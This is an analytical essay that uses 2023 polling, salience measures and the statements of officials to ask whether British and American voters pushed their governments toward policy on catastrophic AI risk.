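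Concern about extinction was less steady. YouGov found it at 37 percent in March 2025 and back at 43 percent in June. The series showed no shift of that size between the pause letter and the Bletchley summit in 2023, or at least none that lasted until November. There were only three readings in 2023, two of them in the same fortnight, so a brief spike that June after the extinction statement could have gone unnoticed.

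### The missing weeks

Officials changed most in Britain, but British polling is the worst for showing whether opinion moved first. The government's turn is easy to date, but only one poll question about AI and extinction was asked there before ChatGPT's release, and after the spring of 2022 it was not asked again until the day after the extinction statement. The United States has better polls, but official language there changed so gradually that it is hard to set a date by which opinion would have had to move to come first.

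For both countries, the most useful polls would have been ones taken between 30 January, when Monmouth finished its interviews, and 3 April, when YouGov began. GPT-4 and the pause letter both came out in that period, and their effects on opinion need to be separated. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled Americans on 14 April, partly to replicate the YouGov and Monmouth questions, but by then anyone who had seen GPT-4 had also had the chance to hear about the letter.

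If YouGov had asked its extinction question on 20 March, six days after GPT-4 came out and nine days before the pause letter made news, the result could have settled a good deal. If around 17 percent had picked AI, the British public would have moved before the experts' best-known warnings and before any change in what ministers said. The likely cause would then be the technology or a slow build-up of worry. If the answer had still been 7 percent, the whole rise would have happened in the following ten weeks, and the warnings would be the most likely cause. In that case, another poll on 20 May would have shown whether the pause letter had been enough to alarm people or whether it took the extinction statement.

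## Whether concern was strong enough to press politicians

In April 2023, nearly half of Americans polled by YouGov said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Concern that widespread could still have been too weak to change anyone's vote. Its effect on politicians depended on how firmly people held the view and whether they thought about AI at all outside of surveys.

### AI in a list of nine threats

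In its second poll, on 7–11 April, YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens how concerned they were about nine ways humanity might end, including AI. AI ranked fifth, with 46 percent at least somewhat concerned, behind nuclear weapons and a world war (both 66 percent), pandemics (53) and climate change (52). Fewer were concerned about an act of God (42), an asteroid (37), a global inability to have children (31) or an alien invasion (25).

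A quarter of respondents said they were concerned about aliens wiping out humanity, so stated concern about the other threats may also reflect very little conviction. One in ten were concerned about all nine threats, and some of them may have been clicking through the survey without considering their answers.

Before naming any cause, YouGov had also asked how concerned people were about human extinction in general, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned. Slightly more were concerned about extinction caused by AI, and many more about extinction caused by nuclear weapons, even though anyone concerned about a specific cause of extinction must also be concerned about extinction itself. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more plausible than the general case that includes it. Some of the concern about AI therefore probably arose during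 the interview, once people had a specific cause to picture.

In the same poll, 18 percent said that humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, as did 30 percent of adults under 30. Most of them were probably expressing a gloomy mood rather than a firm belief, which would have given them little reason to save for retirement.

### Concerned about it or expecting it

The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out that people who say they are concerned about extinction may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that the thought makes them anxious. Its online poll of 2,444 American adults in April tried to separate these meanings. Only 9 percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50 years. Asked how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects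 of any kind, 72 percent said only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10 percent said a lot or more. Asked to choose the most likely cause of extinction, 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war.

Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the daily-life question is weakened by the lack of a comparable figure for other issues. Perhaps few people spend their days worrying about inflation either, even though many vote on it.

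The best British evidence comes from Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023), because it surveyed 5,098 people from a probability-based panel. It found that 19 percent thought AI was likely to lead to human extinction, 54 percent thought this unlikely, 18 percent said neither and 9 percent didn't know. Ipsos published the results in November but conducted the survey on 14–20 September, before Sunak's speech on AI's dangers and the Bletchley summit.

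In YouGov's April poll, 44 percent of Americans called extinction by AI at least somewhat likely, more than twice the British figure from Ipsos. Americans may have been more fearful, but Ipsos also offered a middle answer and used a different kind of sample, which could explain some of the gap. Neither result shows that concern was fake, since people can sensibly worry about unlikely events, as they do when they insure their houses against fire. But nearly three times as many Britons thought extinction unlikely as thought it likely, so a minister who warned about it was not repeating what most voters already believed.

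Britons were also less worried for themselves than for the country. In the Ipsos survey, 52 percent saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity for national security, but only 29 percent said the same about themselves. Sixty percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, while about a quarter had no view on whether it was doing enough. But 59 percent said they knew only a little about the technology, and people who know little about AI may support more regulation without noticing if ministers do nothing.

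### The AI Policy Institute's July poll

The highest figures of 2023 came from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for limits on AI and wanted the figures to be high. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters online for AIPI on 18–21 July. AIPI's announcement first says that 83 percent of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, but later gives the figure as 86 percent. According to AI Impacts' list of surveys, 28 percent called such an event extremely likely, 25 percent very likely and 33 percent somewhat likely, which adds up to 86. The 83 percent figure seems to be a mistake, though AIPI still had it on its homepage in 2026.

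The announcement also reports that 72 percent wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. These figures seem to come from two different questions. AI Impacts lists one on which voters split 72 to 12, and another on which they split 82 to 8 after reading brief arguments. These errors are small, and the first makes the public look less worried than it was.

The choice of answers matters more. According to AI Impacts, this poll offered three degrees of belief (extremely, very and somewhat) but only one of disbelief (not at all). Voters with mild doubts had to choose between "somewhat" and outright denial, and AIPI counted "somewhat" as agreement. Its finding that 76 percent were concerned about a threat to the human race rests on the same kind of scale, and 33 of those 76 points are people who were "somewhat" concerned. Monmouth University (2023) offered two degrees of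 worry and two of unconcern, and 28 percent of its respondents chose "not too worried", an answer that AIPI's voters did not have. This could account for much of the gap between Monmouth's 55 percent in January and AIPI's 76 percent in July.

Three pollsters asked Americans that summer about the extinction statement, word for word, and got different results. Rethink Priorities found 59 percent agreeing and 26 percent disagreeing on 2–3 June. A YouGov poll dated 5 June in the AI Impacts list found 55 and 18 percent, and AIPI's July poll found 70 and 11 percent. Differences in the samples, answer options and preceding questions could all have contributed, as could the seven weeks between the first and last polls.

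In the Rethink Priorities poll, 68 percent of respondents said they worried about AI at most "a little bit" in daily life. Many people must therefore have agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority without worrying much about AI themselves.

### How wording changed support for slowing AI

Politicians may care less about what voters fear than about what voters want done. In early April, YouGov told more than 20,000 Americans that over 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked if they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. 69 percent said they would. The question quoted only one side, so in its second poll YouGov randomly assigned each person one of three wordings. Support was 57 percent with no arguments, 61 percent with the original wording, and 60 percent with a version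 that added the critics' case.

The experiment found no measurable effect of wording, but with about 333 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups was about 7.5 points, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Support changed more between the two polls, falling 8 points on the same question within a few days, which is more than the margin of error of about 5 points before weighting. The letter was no longer fresh news by then, and people in the second poll had just considered nine ways for humanity to end, which may have made AI seem like one danger among many.

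Public First (2023), a British polling company, changed the question more drastically. It surveyed 2,052 American adults online in March and gave them the option of saying that AI development should continue at about the same pace. More people chose that option than wanted it to slow down.

| What Americans could support in 2023 | Poll | For slowing or pausing | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI, with "about the same pace" as an option | Public First, March | 33% | 11% speed up, 39% same pace |
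| A pause on AI research, after hearing both sides | Rethink Priorities, April | 51% | 25% |
| A six-month pause on some AI development, no arguments | YouGov, April | 57% | 22% |
| A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | AIPI, July | 49% | 25% |
| Slowing AI, as opposed to developing it more quickly | AIPI, July | 72% | 12% |
| Going "slowly and deliberately", as opposed to speeding up, after brief arguments | AIPI, July | 82% | 8% |

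In every row, more people wanted to slow or pause AI than wanted the opposite, so this preference was real. But its size ranged from 33 to 82 percent depending on the answers offered, and a politician could find a number to suit almost any position. Support also held up when YouGov included the critics' case, which warned that the letter threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits". But none of these questions asked whether the issue would affect anyone's vote, so the polls are good evidence that voters would have tolerated caution but poor evidence that they would have punished a politician for the lack of it.

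### Which generation was worried

Older Americans were more worried than younger ones in Monmouth University's January poll, but YouGov's April poll found the reverse. Monmouth's write-up says that worry "decreases with age", but its figures show worry increasing with age.

Chance might explain part of Monmouth's 15-point gap between the youngest and oldest age groups. The margin of error on that gap is about 14 points after weighting, if the age groups were about as large as their shares of the population. YouGov's 30-point gap is far too large to be chance, but much of it may have had little to do with AI. Among people under 30, 62 percent were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, compared with 29 percent of those aged 65 and over.

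Other polls mostly match YouGov's. Ipsos found that Britons over 65 were more likely than others to call extinction by AI unlikely, and Rethink Priorities found that expectations of extinction fell with age. But in the same Rethink Priorities poll, the oldest people appeared to be the most supportive of a pause, and in Rethink Priorities' June poll, people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the extinction statement. A 70-year-old can consistently doubt that AI will kill everyone and still want companies to slow down. It is harder to see what settled opinion would lead the young to fear extinction most and also be the least willing to make preventing it a priority.

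A campaign manager who read all these polls in the summer of 2023 could not have told which generation cared about the issue. That would have been a practical problem for anyone hoping to win votes on it, because older people vote at higher rates.

### A 1 percent chance or a 15 percent chance

Estimates of the probability of extinction varied even more. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI's future, reviewed 28 surveys in *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023). The median American put the risk at 1 percent in one survey and 15 percent in another.

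The lower figure comes from Public First, which asked in March about the next hundred years and offered six fixed answers, with 1 percent the third-lowest. People who are unsure often pick an answer near the middle of a list. The higher figure comes from Rethink Priorities, which asked in June about the period to 2100 and let people give any percentage, so those who meant "not very likely" may have written 10 or 20. The most common answer was still about 1 percent, and 13 percent of people said there was no chance, but enough gave very high numbers to raise the average to 26 percent. The extinction statement had come out days earlier, so news as well as framing may have raised the June figure.

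The Forecasting Research Institute got a much wider range from a single group of college graduates. When it asked them for a percentage, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. When it gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and had them fill in "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million.

AI Impacts argues that people's true estimate, "insofar as they exist", must be far below 15 percent, because they rank several other threats above AI. If AI and four other threats each had a 15 percent chance of ending humanity, and the threats were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 percent. Few people seem to think extinction this century is more likely than not. But the argument assumes that people's answers are consistent with one another, and little in the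 polls suggests that they are. Many respondents probably had no estimate until a pollster asked for one, as Zaller's account of survey answers would predict.

Voters can worry about a danger without being able to say how likely it is. Hardly anyone could state the probability of another financial crash, yet governments fear voters' anger about one. Because the estimates of AI risk were unstable, a figure such as 15 percent or 46 percent does not show how strongly people held their views. Whether people mentioned AI without being prompted is a better sign of whether it worried them.

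### The most important problem

Gallup, an American pollster, regularly asks people to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list to choose from. Gallup (2023) interviewed 1,013 adults by telephone on 3–25 April, just after the pause letter became news. The government and poor leadership came first, at 18 percent, followed by the economy in general (14 percent), inflation (9) and immigration (8). Gallup had no category for AI. The nearest was "Advancement of computers/technology", which about two of the 1,013 people mentioned.

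Respondents could name several problems, so they could mention AI as well as the economy. A few who were worried about AI may have been counted under unemployment (2 percent) or miscellaneous answers (7 percent), but even allowing generously for them, the total must have been tiny. In the preceding months, from January to March, the technology category was either below half a percent or empty.

Answers to the question about the country's most important problem can change quickly when people are alarmed. On 27 March, two days before the pause letter made headlines, an attacker killed six people at a school in Nashville. The share of Americans who named guns as the most important problem rose from 1 percent in March to 7 percent in April. AI was also in the news that week, with coverage of the letter's famous signatories and talk of the end of civilisation, but the share who named technology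 did not change.

The result changed little afterwards. In September, AI Impacts put the share of people whose top issue was AI at less than 1 percent, and Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2024) shows the technology category still below half a percent in December 2023. AI did only slightly better when pollsters asked about it by name. In a Fox News poll from May that AI Impacts lists, 56 percent of registered voters were concerned about AI, which placed it 13th of 16 issues.

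Gallup's question is a hard test of public concern because it records only what comes to mind first. In September 2022, the month after President Biden signed the largest climate law in the country's history, just 3 percent of Americans named the environment. An issue that few people name can still influence politicians if a party's activists, donors or organised groups insist on it. Climate change had the backing of all three, while few such groups were pressing politicians about AI in the spring of 2023.

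### What Britons thought of first

In YouGov's poll from the week of the summit, 18 percent of Britons thought first of humanity's survival when AI came up, and 50 percent of everyday matters such as jobs.

These figures don't measure how often AI came up in daily life, because the pollster had already raised it. Someone who thinks of extinction whenever AI is mentioned may rarely hear it mentioned. The 18 percent is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of Britons for whom catastrophic AI risk was salient than to an estimate of that share.

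If governments had been responding to voters' most salient worries about AI, they should have focused on jobs and deepfakes. The Trades Union Congress, which represents most of Britain's unions, warned Sunak during the summit week not to lose sight of AI's "here and now" threats to jobs. It had millions of members, and far more voters shared its priorities than feared extinction. In the United States too, AI Impacts found that misinformation, automation and loss of privacy were the most salient worries, with losing control of AI less prominent.

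### The reply from latent opinion

Those who think the public led can accept all of this and still defend their view. The political scientist V. O. Key argued in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961) that politicians worry most about latent opinion, which their own decisions could provoke. If he was right, a low score on Gallup's question would do little to reassure politicians.

R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators consider the preferences inattentive citizens might come to hold, and estimate how likely something is to arouse those preferences. This is more likely when a policy's effects are large and quick, and when someone, such as a rival candidate or a campaign group, has a reason to point them out. Voters must also be able to trace the harm to a politician, which requires them to notice an effect, connect it to something the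 government did, and see what that politician contributed.

Such a politician could change course while the polls stay flat if the issue becomes more likely to matter at the next election. The expected loss from ignoring an issue is roughly *p* × *v*, where *p* is the chance that the issue becomes salient before the election and *v* is the share of the vote the politician would then lose. Suppose a senator's adviser thinks that neglecting AI would lose the senator 3 points if AI became an election issue. In 2021 the adviser puts the chance of that at 1 percent, so the expected loss is 0.03 points, too little to justify the senator's attention. After ChatGPT the adviser puts the chance at 20 percent, and the expected loss rises to 0.6 points, enough to matter in a close race. In this invented example, the incentive to act grows twentyfold without any voter becoming more worried.

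AIPI tried to act as the campaign group in Arnold's account. Catastrophic AI risk meets his other conditions less well. Its effects had not yet occurred, and Congress's failure to pass a law is hard to trace to any one of its 535 members. A president or prime minister is easier to blame. If politicians were acting on latent opinion about AI, heads of government should have moved more readily than ordinary legislators.

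Latent opinion is also an odd explanation for concern about extinction, because no voters would be left to punish politicians. A politician who feared voters' anger would have been thinking of a smaller disaster, such as an AI-assisted attack or an accident that killed hundreds of people. In AIPI's poll, 53 percent called an accidental catastrophe extremely or very likely, which suggests that many voters found such a disaster plausible. Latent opinion could therefore explain why governments wanted to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, but it explains less convincingly why they talked about human extinction.

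### Telling anticipation from indifference

A politician who acts on latent opinion can look the same from outside as one who ignores voters altogether, since both act while salience is close to zero. They differ in what they expected, which more national polls would not reveal, but evidence of it might be found in several other places.

Members of Congress who had announced their retirement offer one test of whether politicians acted because they anticipated voters' concern. They heard the same experts and used the same chatbots as their colleagues, but had less to fear from voters. If they took up catastrophic AI risk just as readily, the fear of losing votes probably mattered little. If members in close races were much quicker to act, it is more plausible that they were anticipating voters' concern. Appointed officials offer a similar comparison, although they may also act on behalf of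 an elected superior who does worry about votes.

The dangers politicians stressed are also evidence of whether they were responding to voters. Of seven risks in AIPI's July poll, voters were most concerned about hackers using AI to get at their personal data, at 81 percent, according to AI Impacts. A politician trying to guard against future voter anger would probably start with that risk, or with jobs, and add catastrophe because a large accident would be so damaging. One who talked mainly about extinction more likely got that priority from experts than from voters.

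Public gestures are harder to interpret. A politician who expects to have to defend himself to voters later will want to be able to point to a speech or a bill with his name on it, while one who is indifferent to voters can work through private briefings. But a leader who wants to impress other governments or be remembered will also give speeches.

The most direct evidence would be written records from before May 2023. A party that expected AI to matter at the next election would probably have paid for private polls or focus groups on it, and its advisers would have written memos about what might happen if an accident occurred while the party was in power. Such documents would support the latent-opinion account, even though almost no voters were naming AI as a problem. If the files held only technical briefings and notes of meetings with companies, it would be hard to argue that anticipated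 public anger had played much of a part.

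## Whether officials acted on what the public wanted

If voters pressured officials into the 2023 turn, that should show in how officials explained it and in the policies they chose. The explanations are imperfect evidence, since a politician can cite a poll to defend a decision he made for other reasons.

### How Sunak explained himself

Responding to the extinction statement on 30 May, Sunak said that people "will be concerned" and that he wanted them reassured. He was predicting that the reports would worry people, and did not claim that voters had already raised the issue with him. By then he had discussed AI with other leaders at the G7 summit in Japan and met the heads of the AI companies, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. The remark is compatible with latent opinion, since a prime minister may want to calm people before they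 get angry.

His speech of 26 October also put the experts first. He quoted the extinction statement and argued that when "so many of the biggest developers" of AI warn of such risks, leaders have a responsibility to act. He spoke of "new fears" and promised "peace of mind" three times, but he cited no polls and said nobody needed to lose sleep over extinction yet. According to the UK Government's text of the speech, he refused to put "short-term demands ahead of the long-term interest of the country". An unpopular prime minister with an election approaching had good reason to present himself that way, so the speech is only weak evidence that voters did not influence him.

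A week after the Bletchley summit, MPs questioned two of the people who had worked on it, Matt Clifford and the civil servant Emran Mian. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Clifford attributes the timing to the technology. He said GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected the models of 2024 to have had between 10 and 100 times that investment, with abilities that not even their makers could predict. Mian gave three reasons for the AI Safety Institute: companies were rushing to sell their products, they should not assess their own work, and the science of testing AI was so new that it needed public money.

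Clifford did mention the public, saying that heavy investment in AI had made both "the public and policymakers" interested in it. This is close to the account in which the same events influenced both groups, though he described interest in AI rather than fear of it. Even if the prime minister was worried about votes, neither man was likely to tell a parliamentary committee so.

### What senators heard

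US senators referred to public attention more directly. At the hearing on 16 May where Sam Altman testified, the Republican senator Josh Hawley said that it could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". The transcript, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), also records Richard Durbin, the committee's chairman, saying that the Senate's founders had designed it to slow things down and not to "react to public sentiment". A month later Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, told colleagues that the public was "more conscious of this technology than ever before", according to *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks In Advance Of Tomorrow's Speech At CSIS*. Hawley and Schumer were describing public awareness, which could make a hearing worth holding even if nobody had demanded one.

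The clearest sign of pressure from constituents comes from Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings. On 25 July he said the word he had heard "again and again and again", in Connecticut and around the country, was "scary". He said he would tell people about the benefits of AI, but their attention stayed on the image of a machine out of control, perhaps creating viruses that could start a pandemic. He said these fears "need to be addressed" and that he had concluded the country needed some kind of regulatory agency. The transcript is in a second volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

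The fear Blumenthal met in Connecticut is roughly what the case for public leadership predicts, and it was fear of catastrophe, not of cheating or lost jobs. But the order of events counts against that case. Blumenthal had opened the May hearing with a computer-generated copy of his own voice reading a text by ChatGPT, and by July he thought this had "deeply frightened" many people. In May he had also called the prospect of AI propaganda "more than a little scary", and credited the word to Altman. Some of the fear he met may therefore have come from his own hearing or from the experts he invited, although "scary" is a common enough word that people could have chosen it themselves. He had also called for compulsory testing in May, so what he heard afterwards could at most have strengthened a view he already held.

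By September he was describing "a hunger for rules and guardrails". In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), he based this on the response to a plan he and Hawley had just published and on his conversations with industry leaders such as Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft.

Schumer relied on experts even more openly. He announced his own plan on 21 June after months of talks with more than 100 developers, executives, scientists, workforce experts and advocates. When he said "I hear you loud and clear", he was addressing leaders from technology, business, universities, trade unions, civil rights groups and the arts. Unions and civil rights groups speak for large numbers of people, so the audience represented more than the industry. Still, Schumer said the legislators' job was "to listen to the experts" at a series of forums, including one on "doomsday scenarios".

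Senators could have cited polls. On 4 May the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, published a poll in which 54 percent of respondents wanted Congress to act swiftly. The question, as reported in *By 2-to-1 margin, voters nationwide want Congress to regulate AI* (2023), described regulation that promotes "privacy, fairness, and safety", which few people would oppose. The group cited the public's wish for swift action again on the day Altman testified, in *My worst fear is that we cause significant harm to the world* (2023). It also found that a third of Americans were still undecided. Although the group was using public opinion to press Congress, it took this finding as a sign of "how public policy will shape public opinion".

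### The nine-country survey

The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation hired the pollster Deltapoll to interview 10,163 adults online in nine countries between 9 and 13 October, ahead of the Bletchley summit. In Britain, 76 percent agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI, and 62 percent would support a "government-backed AI safety institute" that did the testing. The results appeared in *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* on 27 October, the day after Sunak announced that he would set up such an institute.

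Sunak announced the institute only 13 days after the last interview, and the government had been working toward it for months. Ministers could in principle have seen the results before deciding, but the government had announced the taskforce that became the institute in April. Clifford told MPs that Sunak had announced over the summer that three leading AI companies had agreed to give the taskforce access to their models. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the institute as the taskforce on "a permanent footing", after four months of building a team. The wording of the survey also counts against the idea that it shaped the policy, because whoever wrote the question about an AI safety institute already had one in mind.

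The survey may have been meant for other governments as much as for British voters. It covered the G7 countries, Singapore and South Korea. At the summit, companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release, and Clifford listed the governments involved as those same countries plus Australia. Majorities in every surveyed country supported testing, from 51 percent in Japan to 65 percent in Italy, so a British negotiator could have told almost every government in the agreement that its own citizens supported it. In the same survey, agreement with the extinction statement ranged from 40 percent in Germany to 56 percent in South Korea.

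The dates suggest that the government was using the survey to check support for a policy it had already chosen. Still, if most Britons had opposed the institute, Sunak might have presented it differently or said less about it. The same centre also runs a regular survey of attitudes to AI, which, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *The tide is changing* (2023), informs the government's approach to future policy.

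### What they said later

In later accounts, officials gave voters no larger role. In January 2024, Schumer credited the Senate's progress to the forums and Senate committees, and said "We have listened to experts in tech", according to the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to Digital Watch's summary, *Keynote-Rishi Sunak* (2026), Sunak said in a keynote two years later that the first summit began with safety to address emerging risks.

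Rishi Sunak told the journalist Francis Elliott, in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, that he wished he had spoken to the country more about the coming change and done more to prepare voters for it. This regret suggests that the public was not ahead of him, since politicians do not usually feel they should have prepared voters for something voters had been urging on them. But the interview was largely about jobs, and Britons might have needed preparing for unemployment even if they already feared extinction. Sunak also now advises Microsoft and Anthropic, as Brad Smith noted when he interviewed him in 2026, which may affect how he remembers the companies' role.

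### What majorities favoured and what governments did

Polls that asked about specific policies can be compared with what governments did in 2023. In January, Monmouth University asked Americans whether they would favour a federal agency to regulate AI, similar to how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Fifty-five percent were in favour and 41 percent were opposed. The margin of error on that 14-point lead is about 11 points, so supporters probably outnumbered opponents, though perhaps not by much.

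The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that the 1,118 voters YouGov surveyed for it on 2–6 September opposed, by two to one, making powerful models open source, so that anyone can download and alter them. On 13 December, shortly after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, the institute asked another 1,222 people whether the United States needed similar rules. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI published its own YouGov poll in *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), the day before Sunak's October speech.

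| Policy | Poll, 2023 | Result | What the government had done by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A federal AI agency like the FDA | Monmouth University, US, January | 55% for, 41% against | No agency |
| Open-sourcing powerful models | AI Policy Institute, US, September | 23% for, 47% against | No restriction, but an order to consult the public |
| A seat for regulators on AI companies' boards | AI Policy Institute, US, September | 66% for | Nothing |
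| Required testing of powerful models, as in the EU | AI Policy Institute, US, December | 64% for | A duty to report test results, and voluntary commitments |
| Power to shut down the riskiest AI research | AI Policy Institute, US, December | 64% for, 16% against | Nothing |
| A government-backed institute to test AI | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, UK, October | 62% for | An institute, with access that companies grant voluntarily |
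| A global watchdog for AI | ControlAI, Britain, October | 78% for | A summit and a non-binding declaration |
| Preventing superintelligent AI | ControlAI, Britain, October | 60% for | Nothing |

Government action matched public opinion most closely on testing. Most people wanted somebody other than the companies to check powerful AI systems, and both governments began building the means to do so. They differed from majorities mainly over whether to compel companies. In July seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, but Blumenthal called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". Clifford told MPs that companies could in theory walk away from the Bletchley testing agreement "tomorrow". Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate" because it believed in innovation and could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

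Voluntary promises were a poor match for public opinion, particularly because people did not trust the companies. In AIPI's July poll, 82 percent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. Around the time of the summit, PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit* reported that more than half of Britons thought large technology firms had too much influence over AI policy. But in AIPI's September poll, 68 percent of voters thought that companies calling for strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public. Voters seem to have believed the companies' warnings while wanting someone else to enforce the rules. Neither government did anything to bring about the slowdown that most American voters told AIPI they favoured.

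President Biden's executive order of 30 October came nearer to what majorities wanted, because it required the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's Executive Order* reported a poll, taken after Biden signed the order, in which 69 percent of voters supported it, 15 percent opposed it, and 75 percent thought the government should do more. AIPI wanted that result, but Ipsos, which had no campaign to run, found something similar. Its *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI* reported that more than 70 percent of both Democrats and Republicans supported standards for testing whether AI is safe. Approval after the order was signed doesn't show why Biden acted.

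Even a close match between policy and public opinion would be weak evidence of who had influenced whom, since experts often wanted the same things as the public. Blumenthal and Hawley's September plan came closer than any other in Congress to majority opinion in these polls. It called for licences for companies doing high-risk work and an independent body to oversee them. At the hearing where they discussed it, Microsoft's president also asked for licences and an independent agency, and RAND's Jeff Alstott had been circulating a licensing plan since April. Governments also had to consider each other. The United States announced its own safety institute at Sunak's summit, and Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) describes Washington as unwilling to let Britain take much of the lead.

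The more useful cases are policies that voters favoured but most well-placed experts did not. Company heads and most advisers around Sunak wanted testing, but not regulators on company boards or a general slowdown. Governments sided with the experts on those last two policies.

### Why the mismatch is weak evidence

Legislatures can take years to do what voters want. In the week before Altman testified, Durbin's committee approved four bills on the abuse of children online, an issue he said had been waiting for attention for almost two decades. An American president cannot create a regulator with the FDA's powers unless Congress passes a law. A politician who was worried about voters' views in the summer of 2023 and wanted to show them action by the winter might well have chosen company promises and a summit because they were quick.

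Congress may also have been following some of the public. In Monmouth's poll, 55 percent of respondents favoured an AI agency, but support was 70 percent among Democrats and only 36 percent among Republicans, who controlled the House. If members of Congress respond mainly to their own party's supporters, as Barberá and colleagues found, a Republican House that declined to create an agency was doing what its voters wanted, despite the national majority in favour.

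People can also answer a poll question without having a firm view on it. When AIPI asked about a federal agency in July, 56 percent supported it, almost the same as in Monmouth's January poll, but only 14 percent opposed it and 30 percent were unsure. Monmouth's interviewers recorded "don't know" only when people volunteered it, and 4 percent did. Much of the opposition in January, and some of the support, may therefore have come from people with no firm view. It is hard to believe that 66 percent of voters had a settled opinion about the boards of AI companies before YouGov asked. AIPI acknowledged a similar problem with its question on open-source models, which it had simplified because few respondents would know what a model's "weights" are.

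AIPI sometimes asked people to choose between two good things. In its poll on the executive order, 71 percent said restricting AI's dangerous capabilities was more important than expanding access and lowering prices, and 15 percent said the opposite. That is better than asking about safety alone, but respondents still did not have to give anything up. Governments would have had to deal with the companies, the lost investment and the work of drafting a law, so they could have taken public opinion seriously and still done less than majorities asked for.

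### Comments that officials asked for

Governments can also ask citizens directly. Before the Bletchley summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wrote that public voices were "frequently overlooked or absent" as governments rushed to make AI policy. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) tested how well three governments listened when they invited comments on AI. They listed everyone who responded, looked at how officials publicised each consultation, and checked whether officials later showed they had used the comments.

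| Country | Open for comments | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1 June–4 August 2023 | 510 |
| Colombia | 29 January–6 February 2024 | 73 |
| United States | 20 February–27 March 2024 | 326 |

In each country, far less than 1 percent of the population took part. Aaronson and Moreno concluded that all three governments had informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their comments, but that none had been "responsive", because none had really changed its policies as a result. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed and kept the draft's structure and content.

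The verdict seems a little harsh on Australia, which also held roundtables and an online town hall. It published a response that matched people's concerns to planned measures, and set up a temporary expert group that submissions had helped to inspire. The finding on the United States rests mostly on a lack of evidence, because American officials did not explain how the comments had affected their report. The comments may have influenced it, but there is no way to trace how.

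The study provides little evidence about what caused the 2023 turn. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, ran the American consultation, which dealt only with whether companies should release their models' weights. Biden's October order had required the consultation, so it was a result of the turn. Australia's ran while the turn was under way, but Australia was not one of the governments leading it, and the study does not cover Britain. Written comments also put little electoral pressure on anyone, and a senator who ignores a few hundred of them may still worry about millions of voters.

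The people who comment can also disagree with the wider public. Aaronson and Moreno found that the 81 individuals who commented anonymously in the American consultation strongly favoured open-source AI. Voters in AIPI's September poll had opposed it by two to one. If the agency had followed those commenters, it would have met the study's standard for responsiveness while going against the majority in the poll.

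## Whether weak electoral pressure explains the neglect before 2023

If the British and American governments neglected catastrophic AI risk before 2023 because voters gave them no reason to act, electoral pressure should have risen before policy changed.

### What the explanation implies

The explanation has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a lack of electoral pressure was enough to cause neglect, so a government that expected neither reward nor punishment from voters would have ignored the risk whatever else happened. In the weak version, ministers ignored the risk for some other reason, such as never having heard a convincing case for taking it seriously, and the lack of pressure only allowed them to do so without losing votes.

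| | Government neglects the risk | Government acts on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Little electoral pressure | Fits both versions | Counts against the strong version |
| Strong electoral pressure | Counts against the weak version | Fits both versions |

The 2023 turn seems to belong in the top right of the table. Hardly any Americans named technology to Gallup as the country's most important problem that year, yet President Biden signed an executive order on AI and Prime Minister Sunak held a summit on its dangers. One clear case like this is enough to refute the strong version. It doesn't refute the weak version, which doesn't cover what governments do without public pressure.

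Someone who believes in latent opinion would put 2023 in the bottom right instead, because if politicians expected voters to care about AI by the next election, electoral pressure had risen even though salience had not. But officials who explained their actions in 2023 seldom mentioned such an expectation. Senator Blumenthal came closest, but he had called for mandatory testing before he described his constituents' fears.

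A single exception can't refute the looser claim that weak electoral pressure made neglect more likely without guaranteeing it. Testing that claim would require some years when voters pressed governments hard about catastrophic AI risk, to compare with the years when they did not.

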